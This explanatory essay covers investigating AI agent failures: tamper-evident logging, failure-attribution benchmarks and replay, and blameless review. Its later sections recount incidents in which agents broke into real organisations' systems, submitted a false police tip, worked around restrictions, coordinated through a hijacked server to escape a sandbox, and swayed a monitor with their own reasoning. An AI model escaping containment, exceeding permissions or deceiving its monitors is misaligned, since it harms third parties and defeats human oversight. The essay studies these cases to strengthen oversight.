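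These codes and signatures don't make it safe to leave the only copy with the agent. If the agent can rewrite the whole file, it can recompute every code in the chain, and if it can use the signing key, it can sign a false entry. It could also delete the file. A separate service should therefore write the authoritative copy as each action happens, using an account the agent can't access. The agent can still have a copy to work from.

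In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem than delay, because a service that records network traffic won't capture activity by a tool that runs entirely on the agent's own machine. Logs from outside systems can fill some of these gaps and give reviewers an independent check on the agent's record.

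People may have reasons to alter the record too, particularly if they approved the action that went wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends append-only storage that links each technical change to the approvals and waivers behind it. An investigator could then see who loosened an agent's permissions a month before an incident and who approved the change.

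## Finding the step at which an agent run went wrong

An agent may fail at step 15 because of a decision it made at step 3. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why raw logs often don't reveal the cause of a failure. The paper also describes an agent that reaches the checkout of an online shop and gets an error because it never added a payment method. The log records the error at the checkout, but the agent's mistake was to start paying without checking that it had everything it needed.

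Chance makes the search harder because a language model can respond differently to the same input. An agent that fails a task may succeed on a second try with nothing changed. In one experiment, described below, agents failed 124 simulated office tasks, but only 78 of those failures were systematic, meaning that the agent failed at least two of three attempts. A single successful rerun after a reviewer edits an instruction is therefore weak evidence that the edit helped.

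### People as reviewers

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues at Oregon State University adapted the Army's questions to the assessment of AI agents and called the result After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). In their paper of the same name, they argue that people without a set process may judge the same agent very differently just because they assess it in different ways.

In AAR/AI, a facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the facilitator then describes what was supposed to happen, and an assessor says what did happen, why, and what they learned from it. At the end, the assessor draws general lessons across the decisions. Because the agent takes no part, the assessor has to infer its reasons, whereas a soldier in an Army review can explain his own.

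Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) found both strengths and weaknesses in a first, qualitative study, *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) followed it with a controlled experiment in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI, and assigned them to two groups by coin flip. Everyone watched an agent lose a simplified game of StarCraft II. The agent, which was not a language model, chose its moves by predicting how the game would develop, and participants could see some of those predictions in a diagram.

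The diagram contained ten faults. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would soon have two fighters of a certain type, although the opponent had a single building that could make only one per round. All ten were based on real errors by the agent, but the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice.

Before looking for faults, one group only had to say what the agent had just done. The AAR/AI group also had to say why they thought it had done that and what they would change. They had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another, and they could label the problems they found.

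The AAR/AI group found 23% of the faults on average, about three times the other group's 8%. AAR/AI participants reported about twice as many problems (13.2 against 6.3 per person), yet a larger share of their reports were correct (18% against 12%). Khanna and colleagues write that these participants were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure compares odds, not proportions.

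This is good evidence that a set process helps, since both groups had the same diagram. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* quotes Alan Fern, one of the researchers, as saying that good tools were "only part of the story". But the AAR/AI group also spent longer on the task, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the extra time, the fixed order or the labels. Even with the process, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults in a two-hour session. Reviewers of a language-model agent may do worse, because its reasoning trace may be incomplete.

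Participants whose labels described the kind of fault, such as "bad prediction", tended to score higher than those who wrote "problem2". This may be because more capable participants wrote better labels, but naming types of fault still helps when comparing runs.

### Failure types and decisive steps

MAST, the best-known list of failure types for AI agents, covers systems in which several agents share the work. According to Huo and colleagues, it distinguishes 14 types of failure in more than 1,600 transcripts, and poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. Other researchers studied 120 runs of agents working alone and found agents repeating the same action or ignoring what a tool had returned. A study of 10,000 runs found that a badly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

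An organisation can use such a list to count its failures and decide which safeguards to build first. Finding where a particular run went wrong is a separate task, which researchers call failure attribution.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the problem and published Who&When, a dataset for testing solutions. They call an error in a failed run decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps followed correctly from it. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest.

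*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest point after which no continuation could succeed. Suppose an agent misreads a refund policy at step 3 and makes an irreversible payment of the wrong amount at step 15. The failure step is step 3 under Who&When's definition but step 15 under this one, because the agent could have reread the policy at any time before paying. Reviewers can use step 3 to decide what to teach or clarify, and step 15 to decide where to require a person's approval.

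Three experts labelled the 184 failures in Who&When. It took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They read the transcripts without rerunning anything, so each label is a judgement about what would have happened if a step had gone differently.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. Given the whole transcript, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It found the exact step more often when given one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter runs, GPT-4o with the whole transcript found the right step less often than a random guess would.

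### Newer models and longer runs

Models have improved a lot at this test. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on part of the same dataset in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the short runs, which average nine steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the long runs, which average 29. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. If those are the sizes, one more correct answer on the long runs would have added 3.6 points.

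Real tasks can take far more steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps came after the original error. One agent planning a trip recorded a nightly room price as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the budget but not the room price.

The best of six methods found the exact step in 24.1% of these runs. It summarises the run in segments, picks out suspicious steps, and then checks whether each error was already present in an instruction from another agent. With a stronger model, Kimi K3, it found the exact step in 31.5% of a sample of 200 runs.

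Two graduate students labelling the same run agreed on the step where it went wrong only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled these disagreements before anyone scored the models, but a model's answer that differs from the final label may sometimes be just as good.

A method can also score well without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always names the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and by convention the label marks the point where they did so.

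Naagarajan and Streif then looked for an action that had put the goal out of reach, and could confirm one in only 66 of 596 failures. In those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance. The share of failures with such an action ranged from none to 87% across agents and tasks. Many failed runs evidently contain no single step that put the goal out of reach, and a reviewer who insists on finding one will make one up. Always naming the last step does not explain the gains on Who&When, where the best rule of this kind is right only 12% to 16% of the time.

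### ReplayRCA

Replay means restarting a run from a saved earlier state, with or without one change, to see whether the outcome differs. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test how well AI models diagnose failures, without relying on anyone's opinion about which step was at fault.

The runs come from a simulated office of an online retailer. Agents compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy, a second customer with the same name, or a delivery date that appears only in handwriting on a photographed slip. A program checks the final state of the simulation, including refund amounts to the cent.

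Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures that recurred reliably, with an average length of 66 steps. For each one, a model reads the task and the full transcript, and is told that the run failed but not why. It must name one step and one action to replace what the agent did there. Software then restores the simulation to just before that step, checks that every earlier tool result matches the original, and carries out the new action. The original agent continues alone from there, five times. The diagnosing model can't pass it any advice, because the software removes or shortens free text.

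Some of those continuations would have succeeded anyway, so Canale and Soulis also restart the run five times from the same step with the agent's original action, which they call a placebo. The score is the success rate with the change minus the success rate without it. When they restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, they would have credited those successes to the diagnosis.

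Of the thirteen models tested, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate most, by an average of 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 raised it least, by 32.3. The ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another, because none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose to 47.4 when it used that setting. There were five failures that no model could repair.

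In the run that divided the models most, an agent had paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries and then sent an incomplete email. The models proposed these repairs:

| Step | Replacement action | Models | Success with change | Success with original action | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
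| 34 | Look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Pay a larger refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last proposal turned a run that the agent could often have rescued into one that always failed. With the original refund at step 42, the agent succeeded three times out of five, probably because it got a fresh chance to write the email. A scoring system that allowed near misses might still have given the proposal credit, because it was only one step away from the most popular one.

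A model that chooses the same step as other models doesn't necessarily repair runs well. GPT-6 Astra chose the step favoured by the other models in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing runs. Always choosing the last step also worked poorly. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol do this, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

A model's diagnosis of a single failure is not very stable. GPT-6 Luna examined all 62 failures twice and chose the same step 74% of the time. Its average score hardly changed between the two passes, but the scores for individual failures differed by 21 points on average. A team investigating one incident should therefore ask for several diagnoses and test the promising ones.

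Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs without knowing how the runs would end. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or, once per run, replace the action. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the failing runs by 30.6 points as a supervisor, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed them afterwards. It often used its one replacement early to make the agent read a document, and the agent could still repeat its mistake later. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two roles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, supervised about as well as the best. How well a model explains failures is therefore not a safe guide to how well it will prevent them.

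The main limitation is that all the failures came from three small models in one simulation, and 41 of the 62 came from the same model. Canale and Soulis tried to collect more from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but it produced only three systematic failures in 210 attempts. In replay, it recovered from each at least 60% of the time without help. If that pattern holds, a single failed run by a good agent will often result more from chance than from an error a reviewer could correct.

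### How much ten replays can show

Suppose an agent pays a customer the wrong refund, and a reviewer believes it should have opened the current policy at step 12. The team restarts the run ten times from just before that step and has the agent open the policy each time. The agent succeeds in seven of these runs. In ten more restarts with the original action, it succeeds in two.

effect = success with the change − success without it = 7/10 − 2/10 = 0.5

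The best estimate is that the change raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. But with so few replays, a 95% confidence interval suited to small samples runs from about 7 to 74 points. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small tables, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the change made no difference. The reviewer is probably right, but the change may help by much less than 50 points. If the team ran 100 replays of each kind and got the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 37 and 60 points.

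If the team tests 20 changes at different steps, with ten replays each, one may look good by luck. The team should therefore test the best one again and count only the new replays.

ReplayRCA uses only five replays of each kind per diagnosis. This is reasonable for comparing models, because random variation partly averages out over 62 failures. A team explaining a single incident can't average over many failures, so it needs more replays of that run.

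### What replay adds, and where it fails

A team can test a claim about what would have changed the outcome of an agent's run by replaying the run with that change. Reviewers of human actions cannot do this. Nobody can send the riflemen in the Army's practice exercise over the hill again with a tank covering them, so the claim that a tank would have saved them remains a judgement. "The agent should have read the policy" is usually an unhelpful remark in a post-mortem, but with replay the team can treat it as a prediction and check whether reading the policy changes the result.

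Replay requires an environment the team can restore. The team can reload a copy of a database, but it can't unsend an email, and replaying a payment in a live system could pay the customer twice. Websites change, and a company may withdraw the model used in the run. The simulated office avoids these problems because its entire state is in one data structure. If an agent had deleted Bazel's unused address, a useful replay would have had to imitate two months of certificate renewals. For most organisations, replay will be practical only where they already have a realistic test copy of their systems.

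Failures with several causes are also difficult to diagnose by replay. If an agent makes two mistakes and either would ruin the task, correcting only one changes nothing, and the corrected mistake wrongly appears harmless. In ReplayRCA, the 13 failures with three or more kinds of error improved by only 13.4 points on average, compared with 73.5 points for 12 failures in which the agent had left out a refund and all or part of an email. If a failure requires two conditions at once, as Bazel's outage did, removing either one prevents it, so a replay can't show which deserves more attention.

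A repair can work without addressing the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy and correcting the amount both count as successes, and either would satisfy that customer, but correcting the amount does nothing for the next one. Two of the models tested could not see images but did about as well as the others on tasks that included images. This is probably because the repair was often just to make the agent open an image it had ignored, which a model could prescribe without knowing what the image showed. The score also ignores the model's written explanation, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the explanation is correct.

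Sometimes the fault lies in the whole plan. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 runs in which agents had ten hours to improve a language model by training it. The agents were good at fixing bugs and adjusting settings, but they changed their basic training strategy between consecutive training attempts only 2.1% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, another model reviewed an agent's progress and made suggestions. The agent adopted all 22 suggestions that fitted its existing strategy and none of the 21 that would have changed it.

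Lim and colleagues then restarted runs from a saved point with one human instruction to switch strategy. With the same time remaining, these runs beat the agent's own continuation on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points. This is also replay, but it changed the strategy for the rest of the run. A reviewer who replaced one action at a time could easily have missed the need for that change, because each of the agent's adjustments may have been sensible given the strategy it chose at the start.

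## Blame and responsibility when the operator is an AI agent

Once reviewers have found where a run went wrong, they still have to decide who or what should be held responsible. Anthropic faced this question in 2026, after its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), invoked "blameless postmortem culture" and mainly faulted the test set-up. Six weeks later, Anthropic also faulted the models.

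Engineers adopted blameless reviews because fear makes people hide things, colleagues usually mean well, and hindsight makes mistakes look obvious. Some of these reasons apply better than others to AI agents.

### Fear of punishment

Nobody can fire an agent, but its developer can train the model on a review's findings. This may change what the model discloses as well as what it does. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring penalises a model for admitting in its reasoning trace to a shortcut, the model can learn to hide the shortcut, as OpenAI found in its research on cheating.

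Rewarding candour can also go wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. A reviewer would have struggled to tell which of its admissions mattered. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove this and related habits.

Anthropic tries to keep reasoning traces out of training, much as the Army keeps soldiers' admissions out of personnel evaluations. In spring 2026 it found that configuration errors had let reasoning traces into a fraction of its training runs. A developer still has to correct bad behaviour, but repairing the training tasks that encouraged it is safer than penalising the model for writing about it.

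In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, showed what looks like fear. Researchers paused its transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came with a promise that the operators would not read the answer. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, and nobody knows whether its cause resembles what kept nurses in Edmondson's punitive units from speaking up. The researchers did read the answers, and if later models learn from published accounts that such promises are false, the question may stop working.

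Anthropic also tried something close to a blameless policy. An unreleased research model had lost its target halfway through a test and searched for other machines to attack. Researchers replayed the run with an added instruction telling the model that it could use a command to end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then quit every time within four turns of finding that the target was gone. The experiment doesn't show whether the command or the promise of no penalty made the difference, but an organisation can easily provide both.

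### Good faith

Google's rule that a post-mortem should assume good intentions does not apply to agents. A model's dispositions come from its training, and a review may be the developer's first chance to discover a bad one. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and took steps to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records and mislabelling a transcript. These collections show that such behaviour happens, but they do not measure how often it happens.

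Presuming bad faith would be as careless as presuming good faith, so reviewers should test an agent's intentions. They should probably also judge its actions before reading its explanation. This reverses Allspaw's order, in which the facilitator hears the engineer's story before showing anyone the records. Anthropic ran an automated monitor, itself an AI model, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which kept describing the internet as a simulation, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A human reviewer who read the reasoning first might be just as easy to persuade.

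### Hindsight

The rule of judging a decision by what its maker knew at the time still applies, and it is easier to follow with an agent because the transcript contains what the model had received. Anthropic used the transcript of a Mythos 5 run to assess the model without considering how the run ended. It showed separate copies of the model each result from the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1% of its actions.

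Some of that gap may have been reasonable, because the copies had not seen the original instructions, which falsely stated that the model had no internet access. An engineer whose manager says "this is only the test system" will also discount signs that it isn't.

### The people around the agent

The case for blamelessness still holds for the people who develop and manage agents or approve their actions, because they can all lose their jobs or be embarrassed in front of colleagues. For example, Anthropic had to choose between two versions of Mythos 5 that it had trained differently. One had practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that this practice made the model lazy. Anthropic released the other version, which staff found much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, which check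 whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the difference was within the usual variation.

In September Anthropic called this "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". Its account is blameless in the useful sense, because it names nobody and explains why the choice seemed sensible. It is also a little generous to the staff, who had seen a small decline in alignment and accepted it. Anthropic has promised not to accept "this sort of compromise" in more powerful models. Argyris would have called that double-loop learning, because it changes the standard as well as the method.

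An agent is also a convenient scapegoat for these people, because it has no career to ruin and won't object to the draft.

### The July report

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began searching its own security tests on 23 July. It examined 141,006 runs and by 24 July had found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, the agent's task was to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said the agent had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left a connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither company had noticed them, nor had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach.

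Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models had been led to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. It added that Mythos 5 had still gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

The remark about blamelessness concerned the companies. Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed, but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was considerate towards Irregular and probably made it easier for the two firms to work together. A blameless review usually asks why the action seemed reasonable at the time, and the ready answer here was that the instructions ruled out a real internet. But accepting that answer also meant relying on the models' own account of what they had believed.

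### The September revision

By 31 August Anthropic had identified two alignment issues in addition to the operational failure. In its full assessment on 9 September, it called them biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said.

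| Model | What it did | Judgement in July | Finding in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Mistook the internet for a simulation | Explained away strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Stopped when it realised the target was real | Rarely stopped when researchers replayed that moment |
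| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but carried on | Almost never asked whether it had permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's system | Not yet discovered | Tried to quit eight times |

Replays provide the best evidence against Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the software, and edited the results it saw to make the internet look more obviously real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, yet it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If a false belief had been the whole explanation, weakening that belief should have made the action rarer. The model abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on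 the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the software in 22% of replays.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat hopeful but cautious about an apparent trend, because the research model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop when it recognised a real target. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome in the original run may have been luck. In a later simulation of a faulty security exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7. Two still newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

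Opus 4.7 had a different problem and needs to learn to check whether it has permission. A record showing that the target was an established business did not change its behavior, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of those actions only read data. Anthropic would have missed this problem if it had asked only whether the model thought the target was real.

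Anthropic found the fourth incident almost by accident in August, while staff were collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation. Anthropic's July search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The incident had happened in January, so a 30-day limit on keeping transcripts would have destroyed the evidence. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

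The revised findings have weaknesses too. AI models did most of the grading, and attempts to read the models' internal states produced only weak evidence. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, although self-interest is unlikely to explain a revision that made them look worse.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers behaviour the company considers much less severe. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a browsing tool.

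In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

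Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it nine days later, on 7 October, and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic describes the impact of all these cases as minimal. In this case, that was because the police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it.

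The discovery came almost three weeks after Anthropic published the results of its search through 481 million transcripts. Anthropic had looked for signs of internet access and for incidents as serious as the first four, so it could easily have missed a test that was supposed to use live websites and in which the harm was a false statement on a form.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. It is changing Claude's training to reduce this, and has cut off live internet access for internal tests until it is satisfied with its monitoring. Both steps are reasonable responses to the false tip, because the instructions had a gap but did not call for inventing a witness.

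### "Rogue" and "misconfigured"

"Rogue" suggests an agent that has abandoned its instructions to pursue its own aims. Anthropic found no sign of this in the four security incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* applies the word to the incident it fits least. The model, an early version of Opus 4.6, had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into someone else's system.

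The researcher Ranjit Singh argues that talk of models going rogue can hide the choices their developers made. In this case, the developer provided a broken exit and instructions that set no limits on where the agent could look. The model was also partly at fault, because it never questioned whether it had permission to attack those systems.

Other accounts make the opposite mistake. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". Both are right about how the agents got online, but a configuration error does not explain what the agents did once they were online.

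A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helps to separate the two explanations. The Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The July search had found only six such runs among 141,006. The tests are too different to compare the rates directly, but the low July figure is clearly not evidence that Mythos 5 would usually behave well when it can reach real systems.

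A model's bad disposition also results from people's decisions. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it suspects that models too readily assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Its staff also chose to leave practice in accepting failure out of the training. Calling an incident an alignment failure therefore doesn't excuse the developer, which is responsible for the training as well as the test.

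### Two findings in one review

One review can include both findings. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that a configuration error was the immediate cause and that it exposed misaligned behaviour which testing before release had missed. These are contributing causes in the same sense as Bazel's deleted address and its missing alerts. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened in a sealed environment. A more cautious model might also have prevented some of them. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and Opus 5 held back every time. On the research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back, so newer training has not solved the problem.

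Each finding needs its own remedy and its own test. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that the agent can't. These steps don't address biased reasoning. To test a remedy for that, Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that had more training in respecting boundaries and accepting failure. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the version with extra training averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning and the released model about 4.1.

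A team that changes both the environment and the model can't judge the change to the model by counting incidents. If the environment is properly sealed, break-ins will stop whether or not the model has improved, and a model that hasn't improved may break in again the next time someone leaves a connection open. The team has to keep testing the model in simulations, even though a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently there.

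The second finding also affects how far people should trust the model elsewhere. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, citing the incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It says its arguments probably still support a rating of "very low". If the company had blamed only the configuration, it would have had little reason to revise the rating.

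Most organisations that use agents can't retrain them. If a company's agent sent a false tip to the police, the company could forbid form submissions, block the agent's access to live websites or switch to another model. It should also send the transcript to the developer, because fixing the company's instructions would not stop the same model from inventing a witness for another user.

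## How the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was investigated

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. From 11 to 13 July they broke into systems run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took private data and code. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

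On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement had left AI safety researchers with many unanswered questions. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had posted 13 points to investigate. By 30 July he was at OpenAI's offices, examining the records with two people from METR. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page post-mortem, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026).

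### The missed signals

The trouble began during training, with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent with no internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note on that server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

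By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. OpenAI writes that around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission, but it doesn't mention any action that followed.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test did not need to stop.

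Agents had taken control of the server the day before, and they kept it for more than a week. On 4 July their traffic overloaded it. Responders took the server offline the next day and discovered that agents had been running it. By 6 July they had rebuilt it, closed the flaw and reported it to the software's maker, and removed a login that all the agents shared. Responders had identified the agents' message board eight days before the server went down, but the incident response leaders still didn't know about it or see why the agents' communication mattered.

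OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came into use, agents were on the internet again. They had a new message board that afternoon.

OpenAI learned of the attack partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that the break-in had affected its data. Its own investigation began with a 19 July alert, unrelated to Hugging Face, about agents attacking OpenAI's systems. Responders then found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to connect them to the Hugging Face break-in.

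### Why the July repair failed

Argyris and Schon would have called the July repair single-loop learning. Staff fixed the server but still aimed to get the tests running again and still assumed that a repaired server would contain the agents. They did not determine why agents kept trying to get out, or decide whether OpenAI should run such tests before knowing why.

Rebuilding the server erased the old messages but left important contributing causes in place. One was the impossible tasks. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Another cause was the research model's training, which took place partly while the earlier message board was available. OpenAI's review found that the model had been rewarded in training for probing its surroundings, and that it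 probed more often as one of the training runs went on.

Closing one route is weak evidence that the next run will be safe, because an agent that still has an unsolved task may look for another route. This differs from a problem like an expired certificate, which stays fixed once someone replaces the certificate.

This is easier to see now than it was on 5 July. The responders faced an outage and a specific flaw, and they dealt with both quickly. OpenAI describes the later attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so the responders had no earlier case to learn from.

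The decision on 27 June is harder to assess, because OpenAI doesn't explain it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff thought the network was sealed, whether they had the authority to stop a test, or what the consequences of stopping it would have been. A good facilitator would have started with those questions. OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, and it is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately. Its post-mortem is blameless in that it names no employee, but it doesn't explain why the choice made sense to the people who made it, which Allspaw's sources call the second story.

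### Who can stop a test

OpenAI plans to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its plan for safety incidents. The procedure will list behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams respond, and who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

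These changes address the failures well. Such a list would have required the team that saw the message board in May to report it. A named person would have had to approve the restart on 7 July, ideally after hearing from the people who handled the June alert.

OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. Automated monitors check agents' reasoning traces and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of anything worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas the test on 27 June continued because nobody thought it had to stop. This change comes close to double-loop learning.

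OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, although it is easier to design a monitor for an incident that has already happened. But OpenAI had an accurate alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. An earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, so the rule about pausing is probably more valuable than the new monitors. The public document gives no owners or deadlines for the new procedure, and much of it is in the future tense.

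### Three visits to OpenAI

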